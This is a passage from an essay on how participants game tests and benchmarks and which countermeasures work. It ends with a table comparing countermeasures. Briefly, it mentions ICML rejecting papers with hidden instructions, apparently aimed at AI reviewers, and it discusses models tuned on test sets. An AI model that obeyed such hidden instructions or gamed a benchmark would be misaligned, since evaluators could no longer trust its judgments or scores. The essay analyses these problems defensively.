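Publishing the score of every attempt has drawbacks. Companies would reveal unreleased products, and employers might hold it against a job applicant that she needed five attempts at a language test. A weaker rule would require publishing only the number of attempts. Readers could then adjust for luck, but they couldn't tell how much of a high score came from learned style.

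### Penalties

Penalties work best when the offence is unmistakable. Kaggle disqualified the winners of a $10,000 contest on pet adoption for fraudulently obtaining test data and hiding the fact, according to Slashdot's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*. ICML's automatic rejection of papers with hidden instructions also targets a clear offence, because no honest author needs them.

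Most gaming is less clear-cut, and if checks are rare, the penalty must be large to deter it. Suppose gaming earns a participant $1,000, and the evaluator catches it 10% of the time, taking back the gain and imposing a fine. The fine must exceed $9,000 before gaming is no longer profitable. An honest participant who is wrongly accused would then pay the same fine. One-shot participants may be at greater risk, because they are more likely to copy an old trick without realising the evaluator forbids it.

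Giving the trick no credit, as ETS did with memorised text, does less damage when the evaluator is wrong.

### Equal access to practice

Practice tools can give newcomers some of what veterans learn from experience. ICML, for example, offered every author AI feedback before its deadline. Fregonara and colleagues provide the best evidence on what happens when everyone gets the same access, although they studied models rather than people. They trained 36,000 models covering eight designs on each of five benchmarks. For each design, they tried 30 settings and chose the best one using either separate data, which is the textbook method, or the test itself.

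Using the test set for selection raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 points. A design that had this advantage when its rivals did not overtook at least one of them in 18 of 40 cases. When every design had it, the ranking differed from the one without it by only two swaps, both between neighbours that were practically tied. The scores were all somewhat too high, but the right design still came first on every benchmark.

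Fregonara and colleagues conclude that comparing results is reasonable if everyone tunes on the test and openly reports it. Their result depends on equal effort, since each design got exactly 30 tries. A company that can run a thousand tries would still have an advantage over one that can run ten. Random trial and error is also a weak way to exploit a test, and a person or program that learned from each result might gain more.

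Giving everyone equal practice works better for rankings than for fixed pass marks. If practice inflates everyone's scores equally, the ranking stays the same, but more unqualified people reach a fixed pass mark. Raising the mark in response can backfire, as with the subsidies in the previous section.

### Verdicts

| Countermeasure | Cost to honest participants | Gap between repeat and one-shot participants | How long it works | Verdict |
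|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on feedback | Low in contests, higher for people who need to know why they failed | Narrows, unless people pool accounts | Years, if the test is large | Strong against luck, useless against a style bias |
| Secret tasks drawn at random | Noisier scores and less scrutiny of the evaluator | Narrows at first | Until participants have seen much of the pool | Worth using with a supply of new kinds of task |
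| Secrecy about a fixed rule | People can't tell what to improve | Probably widens | Until coaches work it out | Justified for detection lists, not for criteria |
| Refreshes | Preparation goes out of date | Can widen | Weeks to months | Necessary, but never finished |
| Human checks | Higher fees and slower results | Narrows when people decide the score | As long as people keep checking | The most dependable protection for essays and similar work |
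| Held-out checks | Very low | Narrows when they decide the outcome | One round per check | The best choice where correct answers exist |
| Attempt limits | Fewer second chances | Narrows if the limit is the same for all | Indefinitely, but practice on copies gets round them | Useful when scores are noisy |
| Disclosure of all attempts | Loss of privacy | Probably narrows | Unknown | Promising and untried |
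| Penalties | Severe for anyone wrongly accused | Little effect | Indefinitely against obvious cheating | Only for unmistakable offences |
| Equal access to practice tools | Low | Narrows if people can practise equally often | While the standard stays the same | Good for rankings, risky for pass marks |
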